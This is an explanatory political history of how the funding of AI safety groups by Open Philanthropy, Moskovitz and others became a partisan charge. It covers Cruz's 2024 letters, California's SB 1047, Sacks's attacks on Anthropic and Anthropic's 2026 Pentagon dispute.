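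Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. According to NIST, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Still, the policy itself was not entirely partisan. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump's own Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, contains some tasks similar to those in Biden's order and expands voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models.

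## The 2024 campaign: How the funding ties became a charge against Democrats

In September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas accused the organisations behind AI safety of helping Kamala Harris control what Americans could say online. Harris, the Democratic nominee, had led the Biden administration's work on AI. Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took most of his facts about the organisations' funding from Politico, whose sources had complained about billionaires' influence and hardly mentioned party.

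### Safety groups start lobbying

Politico had given him new material in February with "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying," an article about two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Donors who paid for fellows and think-tank research could say they were only supplying expertise, but lobbyists ask Congress for particular laws. The shift to lobbying had begun the previous autumn, when Matsakis reported that the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had registered its first federal lobbyist.

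The known sums were small. According to Legis1, the Center for AI Policy reported $483,720 of lobbying between December 2023 and early 2025, all of it by its own employees. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that "traditional donors" would not pay for the group to continue and that it would close within 30 days unless it found more money. Billionaires trying to buy an AI law would have been unlikely to let one of their two lobbying groups run out of money.

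Companies on the other side were spending much more. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* quotes a later Politico report that IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch were "pouring tens of millions of dollars" into blocking strict safety rules and turning lawmakers' attention to China. The center had an obvious interest in repeating Politico's reporting. Nvidia, which had hired its first lobbyist only in late 2022, criticized a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

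The industry campaign seemed to be working, including on Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who co-chaired the House AI task force, had said in 2023 that cutting-edge AI left him "freaked out". A year later he told Politico that he would need to know "what is the threat or the harm" before he could legislate.

The Substack writer technoskeptic complained in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* that Politico's reporters had written "AI doomsayers" when they could have written "AI safety advocates." The label made a policy position sound like a religious one, and it appeared in Cruz's footnotes as part of the Politico headline.

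In March, Mark Beall, the former Defense Department official who had defended the government's own interest in AI risk, left his testing company, Gladstone, to run what he called "to our knowledge, the first AI safety Super PAC". He told VentureBeat that the PAC would run a national voter education campaign.

### Cruz's inquiry into borrowed staff

Cruz began with staff on loan to federal agencies. At the start of July he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation, asking about anyone they had brought in to carry out Biden's AI order, including staff hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an outside employer keep paying someone who does federal work. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that technology executives had earlier helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration this way. In his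 letter to the science foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz cited Politico's 2023 article on the Horizon fellows.

Cruz had a reasonable complaint about disclosure, since agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office and nobody has a full list. He also pointed out that a White House task force had recommended in April that agencies consider using such exchanges more. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding* (2024) presented the investigation as an inquiry into "Big Tech", although a foundation like Open Philanthropy is not a technology company.

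In a speech summarized in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz was already arguing that Big Tech and the "Radical Left" wanted to give federal agencies power over AI, at the expense of smaller American firms. He did support some AI legislation, and in the same speech he promoted his bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with revenge pornography and deepfakes.

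### The letter to RAND: AI rules as censorship

On 13 September Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND. He argued that the Biden administration had censored social media and was using AI rules to do it again, and that RAND had helped to write those rules. He also said that Open Philanthropy, which he tied to the AI companies, paid both RAND and Horizon, and that the leaders of these organisations and companies were funding Harris. The Senate Commerce Committee published the letter with more than thirty footnotes, which makes it unusually easy to check.

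Cruz began with what he called "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" against people accused of spreading misinformation. He took the phrase from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case about officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The three dissenting justices thought the government had probably broken the law. The other six ruled that the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their injuries, so the Court did not decide whether the government had censored anyone. Cruz's footnote identified the source as a dissent but credited it to Clarence Thomas instead of Samuel Alito, who wrote it.

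Cruz used Harris's speeches to extend his argument from social media to AI. At the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, she had called misinformation and disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy and warned that AI could make them harder to recognize. Cruz quoted her accurately, but he treated her own broad list of concerns, which ranged from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and institutions, as the definition of "AI risks" in Biden's order. The order has its own definitions, and those for the largest models concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

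Cruz's claim about "woke AI 'safety' standards" is the least supported by its footnote. He cited section 4.2 of the order, which contains the reporting rules for very large models, and section 4.4, which is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Section 4.5, which he did not cite there, would have supported the claim better, because it told the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-made content. Labelling content does not remove it, but a critic could fairly ask how the government meant to use such tools.

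He then turned to RAND's own work on misinformation.

| Cruz's claim | His evidence | How far it supports him |
|---|---|---|
| RAND wanted the government to "spy within the metaverse" | A RAND report from 2023 | The passage he quotes is about tracking false information, and "spy" is his word |
| The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for research on misinformation | Contract records from 2021 and 2022 | It did award the contracts, but Cruz's own footnote adds that the administration froze millions of dollars for such research in 2022 |
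| "Watchdog groups" feared that awards like these led to censorship of conservatives and Christians | A Fox News story | Its headline names one group, the Media Research Center |
| RAND was proposing rules on what AI systems may produce | A RAND paper from April 2024 | Two researchers suggested such rules as one option, five and a half months after Biden signed the order |

The April paper is Cruz's best evidence on speech. In it, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider permanent laws. Their suggestions included having the government set requirements for "basic content moderation regimes" and making AI developers liable for content. A conservative who cares about free speech has good reason to object to these proposals. But the paper doesn't show what Jeff Alstott and his colleagues wanted when they worked on the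 order the year before, and nothing in the letter shows that RAND asked anyone to take down a post.

In 2023 Deborah Raji had criticized Open Philanthropy's network for distracting Congress from misinformation and other present harms. In this part of the letter, Cruz accused much the same network of using AI policy to police misinformation. He conflated two groups that were arguing with each other, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about false or biased content. This probably made the charge more persuasive, because many Republican voters were already angry about content moderation and few had any reason to care who funded research on model weights.

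### RAND, Open Philanthropy and the AI companies

Cruz had better support for his claims about RAND's part in the drafting, which he based on Politico's reporting. He erred when he tried to show that RAND was close to companies that stood to benefit.

Cruz cited two personal links between RAND and AI companies. One was Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust, which he had given up nine months earlier. The other was Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. McCauley is poor evidence that RAND was doing OpenAI a favour, because she had voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and was among the former directors who had warned that OpenAI could not be trusted to govern itself. Cruz cited a Reuters story about that warning in the same footnote.

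Cruz described McCauley as an "effective altruism advocate", his only reference to the movement in the argument. He did not explain what effective altruism was or suggest that it had shaped the order.

His largest error was to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The money had gone the other way, with Open Philanthropy giving OpenAI a grant and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, investing in Anthropic. The footnote refers to Politico's February article on lobbying. The links Politico had reported in 2023 justify describing the foundation as tied to the companies, but not as their charity.

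Cruz's error changes the apparent motive for Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND. If Anthropic and OpenAI had financed Open Philanthropy, the gifts would have been corporate money, and the companies would in effect have been paying for rules to keep out their competitors. The documents instead support the view that the donor believed AI was dangerous and also held a stake in one of the companies. In Cruz's version, commercial self-interest was enough to explain the spending, which may be why effective altruism hardly appears in it.

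He correctly put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million. But he wrote that all of the money was for work on the risks of advanced AI, whereas Good Ventures lists RAND's graduate school and a China centre among the uses.

Cruz wrote that Horizon placed AI staff in "federal agencies and D.C. think tanks." He did not mention Congress, where Horizon fellows had worked for two of his Republican colleagues, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and for the Commerce Committee. Mentioning the two senators would have made it harder for readers to see Horizon as an arm of the Harris campaign.

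### The claim about Harris's donors

Finally, Cruz turned a complaint about influence into a partisan one by calling it "unsurprising" that the leaders of these organisations and companies were funding Harris. He cited a Politico guide to how her policies might differ from Biden's and an NPR story by Dara Kerr, available from Michigan Public as *Tech luminaries and VCs go all-in on Kamala Harris campaign* (2024).

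Kerr named many of Harris's supporters in technology, including the former Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the investor Ron Conway. None of the donors she named led RAND, Open Philanthropy, Horizon, OpenAI or Anthropic. She also listed technology figures who backed Donald Trump, including Elon Musk, David Sacks and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

The nearest match in her story is Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a founding investor in OpenAI. He gave Harris $7 million and then said on television that she should replace Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating Microsoft while Hoffman sat on its board. He said he had attached no conditions to the gift. This would have been a good example for Cruz of a rich donor asking Harris for something, but the request was about antitrust policy and had no connection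 with AI safety.

Cruz could have made the narrower, true claim that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's principal donor, was a major Democratic donor, which earlier election records already proved. Using filings released about a week after the letter, Allison and Gordon (2024) reported in *Wall Street pours cash into Harris campaign* that he had given $3 million in August to Future Forward, the main super PAC supporting Harris.

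### RAND's answer

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to reply. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his five requests, which were more careful than the argument before them. These included a detailed account of RAND's part in the order and a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023. He also asked which staff had worked on the order and whether another organisation had paid any of RAND's people. Full answers would have done much to settle whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the drafting.

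RAND does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. After Biden left office, a RAND spokesperson told Fox News Digital that Matheny had played "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". If so, the White House approached RAND first, which makes the work look more like ordinary advice. The statement is consistent with Politico's account, since Matheny could have known about the drafts without writing any of them. It does not cover who paid for the researchers' time.

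### Moskovitz's money and the Republican donors

Moskovitz had given almost nothing to politics before September 2016, when he pledged $20 million to Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. Fortune (2016) reported that this alone would have made him the third-largest donor of the election. He soon promised another $15 million. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* reported that party officials worried he would lose interest once Trump was beaten.

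In the essay announcing the first pledge, Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections, but were giving anyway because they believed in "trying to do as much good as we can". This is effective altruism's reasoning applied to a partisan election. For an opponent who wanted to link the movement to the Democrats, this passage would have been better evidence than anything in Cruz's letter.

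Moskovitz kept giving after Trump won in 2016. Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz* reported that he gave at least $22 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Biden, between the start of September and mid-October 2020, on top of $1 million in July. Sam Bankman-Fried also backed Future Forward that year, so the two richest donors associated with effective altruism were both funding it.

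Estimates of his giving differ because they cover different periods and recipients.

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Pledges to Clinton and allied groups | $35 million | The Forward |
| July to mid-October 2020 | Gifts to Future Forward | at least $23 million | Fox Business |
| Four years to September 2024 | Individual gifts to Democrats | over $55 million | Brice and Rapp |
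| 2024 election | Campaign committees and outside groups | $50.7 million | Newser |

The 2016 figure is the amount the couple pledged. Inside Philanthropy's *Nine Wealthy Donors Who Were Major Players in the Most Expensive Election* (2020) put their actual spending on Clinton and the Democrats at just over $24 million. The 2020 figure stops in mid-October, so it is certainly too low for the whole election. By April 2024, the database LittleSis had recorded $46.9 million from Moskovitz to Future Forward alone, plus $6 million to Priorities USA Action and $3.5 million to Senate Majority PAC, which both support Democrats. The last two rows of the table overlap, so adding them would count some gifts twice.

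For a few weeks in 2024, a Republican could accurately have called Moskovitz and Hoffman the biggest political donors in Silicon Valley. Brice and Rapp (2024), in *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*, found in federal records up to 20 September that each man had given Democrats more than $55 million over four years. The conservative investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ranked next. Those records exclude dark money, which can be substantial on either side.

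Musk then overtook every other donor. Up to August, his largest reported single gift had been $289,100, to the Republican committee for House races. Fortune (2024) reported that in the first half of October he put $43.6 million into America PAC, the group he had founded to support Trump, bringing his total there to $118.6 million for the year. By the end of the election he had given $291.5 million, nearly six times as much as Moskovitz. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*, which uses OpenSecrets data, ranks Moskovitz ninth and Andreessen tenth, with $42.4 million. Moskovitz and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg were the only solidly Democratic donors among the ten.

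Harris also had support from both sides of the AI safety debate. The leading funder of AI safety backed her, and in October Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump, said he would donate to her as well (Carson and McBride, 2024, *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support*). His firm was one of the main opponents of strict safety rules and was lobbying against them.

The charge that AI safety's main donor was a partisan Democrat was correct, and anyone could check it, but it did not show that he was donating to get AI rules passed. Moskovitz began giving in 2016, when no presidential candidate was running on AI, and said he wanted to stop Trump. His political donations were also personal and separate from Open Philanthropy's grants, which were paying for fellows in offices of both parties. But voters and senators could not be expected to distinguish the donations from the grants,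 especially since he had funded both.

### California's SB 1047

In California, some Democrats used the funding ties against other Democrats. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers if they broke the rules and a catastrophe followed.

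The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, which in California means it helped develop the bill and campaigned for it. Opponents could therefore connect Open Philanthropy's grants to the text of a bill through the center. This connection was more direct than any that anyone had found between a Horizon fellow and a federal law. Some investors and start-up founders dismissed the bill as the work of "doomers" and effective altruists.

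Critics also found an ordinary conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, and they said he would profit from a law that made developers pay for such work. Hendrycks resolved the conflict by giving up his stake, but his opponents had already made use of it. He challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to give up their stakes too. The challenge was fair, since investors in AI companies had far more money at stake than he did.

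Support for the bill did not closely follow party lines. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats, opposed it, and Musk endorsed it in August, weeks before he became the largest Republican donor. A Democratic legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, sixteen days after Cruz's letter. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention the sponsors' donors.

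### Foreign groups and the repeal of Biden's order

Cruz returned to the subject of outside influence after the election, when he wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, on 21 November about European organisations working on American AI policy. He accused them of avoiding the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign body to register with the Justice Department (Capeloto, 2024, *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy*).

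Cruz's main target was the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, where Carrick Flynn had worked before he ran for Congress. FedScoop reported that Cruz described it as "seemingly" focused "on left-wing social policy", although the centre studies how to govern advanced AI. Being based in Britain would also not be enough to make its researchers foreign agents. The Justice Department would have to show that they were acting at the request or under the direction of a foreign body.

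The rest of Cruz's case was against the Biden administration. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he complained that it had signed an agreement with Britain in April to align the testing of AI models without giving Congress the text. He also complained that it had then joined a treaty on AI with the European Union and ten other countries without giving Congress a chance to ratify it. He had a point about Congress's role, whatever one thinks of the centre. But in the full letter, which the committee also published, he again described Biden's AI policies as "censorship-enabling".

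In July 2024, two months before Cruz wrote to RAND, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with a long list of Biden's other actions. Neither the platform nor the revocation mentions RAND, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism.

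## 2025 to early 2026: The charge moves from donors to Anthropic

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against a provision in President Trump's main budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that officials at a recent White House meeting had complained about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of people from the Biden administration. One of the company's advisers had opposed Trump's deal to let Gulf states import advanced AI chips. White House staff were also annoyed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

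Until then, opponents had mostly attacked a foundation and the think tanks it funded. Anthropic was an easier target because it had its own lobbyists, asked for particular laws and stood to make a great deal of money from AI, whereas connecting a federal rule to a RAND grant takes several steps. These first complaints were about ordinary politics, and Albergotti's account of the White House meeting mentions neither effective altruism nor Dustin Moskovitz.

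### Former Biden officials at Anthropic

The complaint about hiring was based on fact. The table combines Albergotti's report with lists from The Daily Beast and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks officials who move into industry.

| Person | Job under Biden | Work for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser, then director of the AI Safety Institute | Head of Beneficial Deployments |
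| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology and national security, National Security Council | Head of national security |
| Ben Buchanan | Special adviser on AI | Outside adviser |
| Benjamin Merkel | Liaison to the Senate | Legislative analyst |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security | Head of work with civilian federal agencies |

The Revolving Door Project names two more former National Security Council staff, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. Albergotti cited Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan as Anthropic staff who had worked for Republicans, but The Daily Beast gives dates for Merkel's job in Biden's White House. He may have worked for both parties, which would still make him a poor example of partisan balance.

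These hires tie Anthropic to the Democrats more directly than anything in Ted Cruz's 2024 letter to RAND, but they don't show that the company chose people because of their party. A company that sells to the government and cares about chip exports needs people who know the subject, and most of those leaving government in early 2025 had just worked for Biden. The Revolving Door Project likens Anthropic's Washington operation to OpenAI's because both concentrate on national security and faster permits for data centres.

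David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said Anthropic had hired liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). That description fits Buchanan best, because he had helped design Biden's limits on chip exports and opposed the Gulf deal that replaced them. It fits Chhabra less well, since he testified on competition with China before a Republican-chaired Senate subcommittee in December 2025 (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*), and several Republican senators want stricter chip controls than Sacks does.

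Anthropic was slow to hire senior Republicans. In June 2025, after months of searching, it was close to choosing one for its top government relations job, Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. One of its outside lobbying firms, Avenue Solutions, advertises three decades of relationships with Democratic members of Congress. By March 2026, Anthropic's own team included registered lobbyists from both parties, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026).

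Sacks returned to the hires on 1 March 2026, when he shared an old interview with the investor Marc Andreessen, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. In the interview, Andreessen said Biden officials had told his firm that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". Sacks said the officials behind that agenda now worked for Anthropic. Outsiders can't check Andreessen's account of these private conversations, but Biden's executive order did not stop anyone from founding a company.

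In April 2026, the Washington Examiner connected the hires to the older funding story in a report on how Jason Matheny had brought Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House. The report opened with the claim that Matheny's recruits had pushed for policies Anthropic supported, and it introduced CSET's funder as a major investor in Anthropic, whereas a similar story in 2023 would have focused on a foundation.

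### Sacks and Anthropic in October 2025

The quarrel became public over an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, published on 13 October 2025. In it, he argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), the fight that followed was as much about state laws as federal ones.

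Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening governments into passing rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). 404 Media reported that he had also accused the company of having an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI".

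Sacks's claim about state laws is mostly wrong. By Albergotti's count, states considered about 600 AI bills and enacted about 100 in 2024, the year before Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. In 2024 the company asked for big changes to weaken SB 1047, got many of them, and still didn't endorse the bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so small start-ups don't have to comply. Sacks was right that Anthropic had supported a state AI law, and no other major AI lab supported SB 53.

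His claim about motive is harder to judge. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", an opinion based on his long experience of corporate spin. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator and critic from the safety side, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought this made the company hypocritical, because its work makes building AI look acceptable. Sincere people can still profit from the rules they ask for, but in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) sensibly pointed out that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government.

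Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Moskovitz's donations and Biden's executive order gave Krishnan some evidence of an alliance with the left, but the Horizon fellows in Republican offices did not fit his description.

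Reid Hoffman, Anthropic's best-known defender, made matters worse when he called the company "one of the good guys". He had given $7 million to support Kamala Harris, and his venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and the argument moved from AI to Hoffman's role as a Democratic donor.

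### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered on 21 October without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he listed Anthropic's work with the administration. In July, the company had signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department. Federal agencies could use Claude, its AI model, for $1. Claude also ran on classified networks through partners such as the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania.

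Amodei said that Anthropic hired Republicans and Democrats for their competence and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. He pointed out that the Senate had rejected the ban on state AI laws 99 to 1, so nearly every Republican senator had taken the same position as Anthropic. He answered the "woke" charge by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its rivals' models.

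This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to work for a Republican government, but weaker evidence of its leaders' political views. Amodei has given money to liberal causes and candidates, and he once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". 404 Media thought the statement was meant to calm investors while a White House official was disparaging the company.

Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use and said the company had chosen to portray itself as a foe. In early December, Amodei went to Washington to meet Trump officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the visit as an attempt to mend relations.

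### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks arrived at this phrase in stages. In mid-2025 Barack Obama shared an article about AI and jobs that quoted Amodei's prediction. On X, Sacks warned Republicans that this was part of an "influence operation" organised by "Effective Altruist" billionaires who had long funded "left-wing causes and Trump hatred". He called the operation the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". In October Krishnan wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex".

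Sacks was using the shorter and ruder version by 10 November 2025, when *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported on a post he had written that week, though someone may well have used it before him. Sacks claimed that Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and other effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI.

His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology culture researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn (an early Skype employee) and Vitalik Buterin (the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum). She calculated that together they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concluded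 that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

The $1 billion total is believable, since Open Philanthropy alone had spent more than $330 million by October 2023. But much of the money went to technical research, not publicity. Bankman-Fried's name was useful to Sacks mainly because Bankman-Fried was in prison for fraud. His Future Fund made only about $20 million in AI grants, or 2 percent of the total, and had closed three years before Sacks wrote.

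Sacks argued that the funding had changed public opinion, citing a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. China and the United States differ in so many ways that the gap is almost no evidence about the effect of Open Philanthropy's grants. Americans' specific fears are a better test. Zeff cited a study in which voters worried more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophe, the subject the donors had paid for. If the donors' money had produced the distrust, voters would probably have worried most about catastrophe. Sacks could answer that the campaign also included warnings about jobs. Amodei had given one, but he was running an AI company and was not supported by a grant.

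Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told her that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map used similar language without necessarily coordinating. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is true, but it is still fair for Weiss-Blatt to ask how much of the field depends on one foundation.

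### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI was also asking who paid for AI safety groups. It had demanded documents from several of them in Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Zeff, citing NBC News, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent broad subpoenas to seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which campaigns on AI policy and had filed a brief supporting Musk. The subpoenas asked for communications about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

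Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several groups opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. He said the timing raised "transparency questions" about who funded them and whether they were working together. Asking whether Musk funded his allies is reasonable in a lawsuit against him. It is less clear why OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, a bill OpenAI's own policy staff had lobbied against.

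Kwon and Sacks both suggested that safety groups were fronts for someone richer, but Sacks blamed left-wing effective altruists, while OpenAI was looking for evidence of funding from Musk, the biggest Republican donor of 2024. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that had not received a subpoena, said OpenAI seemed convinced its critics were part of a Musk-led conspiracy. But much of the AI safety community, he said, was very critical of Musk's own AI company, xAI. He thought OpenAI wanted to silence critics and that Sacks was worried because the movement was growing.

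Some people inside OpenAI were uncomfortable as well. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. Many leaders of safety nonprofits would talk to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. In 2023, some of Open Philanthropy's critics had wanted anonymity because they feared losing grants.

### How close is Anthropic to effective altruism?

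Anthropic does have financial ties to effective altruism's funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Moskovitz and Tallinn as early investors in the company and calls them the AI safety movement's most influential donors. FTX held a stake until 2024. Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky's marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei, and Luke Muehlhauser's seat on its board.

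Anthropic and effective altruism also share ideas. Vox Media describes the company's outlook as "heavily informed" by the movement. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher who considers the movement a dangerous cult, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists.

Neither of Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, as Scribner noted. Dario Amodei's October statement denied that Anthropic was partisan, that it wanted to hurt start-ups and that its models were unusually biased, but it did not mention effective altruism. The company's reply to the Pentagon four months later didn't either, although the defence secretary had just used the term against it. Avoiding the subject may have made legal and commercial sense, but it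 left others to describe Anthropic's relationship to effective altruism.

Anthropic has many ties to effective altruism, but calling it an arm of the movement is inaccurate. Nobody has shown that the movement's organisations direct what the company does, and many effective altruists think it should not be building such powerful models at all.

Money may soon flow the other way, from AI to effective altruism. Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to the movement, expects people newly rich from AI to give heavily to causes popular with effective altruists, probably through a few organisations such as Coefficient Giving. Torres expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. If these forecasts hold, Cruz's 2024 description of Open Philanthropy as the AI companies' "charitable arm" will become more accurate.

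### The Pentagon dispute of February 2026

Anthropic and the Defense Department spent months negotiating over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians.

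Talks broke down on 27 February. Trump described Anthropic as left-wing and ordered the whole federal government to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted a statement on X, which the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces in full. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to "strong-arm" the military, and wrote of its "defective altruism". He said the company's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

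Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. He said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. But he also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while the military found a replacement, which seems inconsistent with treating the company as a security risk.

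Anthropic replied that the government had never publicly applied such a designation to an American company and had historically reserved it for the country's adversaries. It also argued that Hegseth had exceeded his authority, because the statute allowed the designation to restrict the use of Claude only in work on Defense Department contracts. Under that reading, a contractor could still use Claude for other customers. This limit mattered a great deal to Anthropic because many large American businesses do some military work.

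### What the label added

Hegseth's case did not depend on effective altruism. A defence secretary could reasonably hold that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses what it buys, whatever the supplier's philosophy. Anthropic's case did not depend on effective altruism or the value of future lives either. Doubts about a weapon's reliability are an engineering matter, and people on both the right and the left object to mass surveillance. One commenter on the forum pointed out that Anthropic had not rejected autonomous weapons on principle, but had only said that the technology wasn't ready.

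The order of events supports this reading. White House officials were complaining about Anthropic's politics in May 2025, yet the Pentagon signed its agreement with the company two months later. Between then and February 2026, Anthropic's founders and early investors stayed the same, but the two sides failed to agree on terms.

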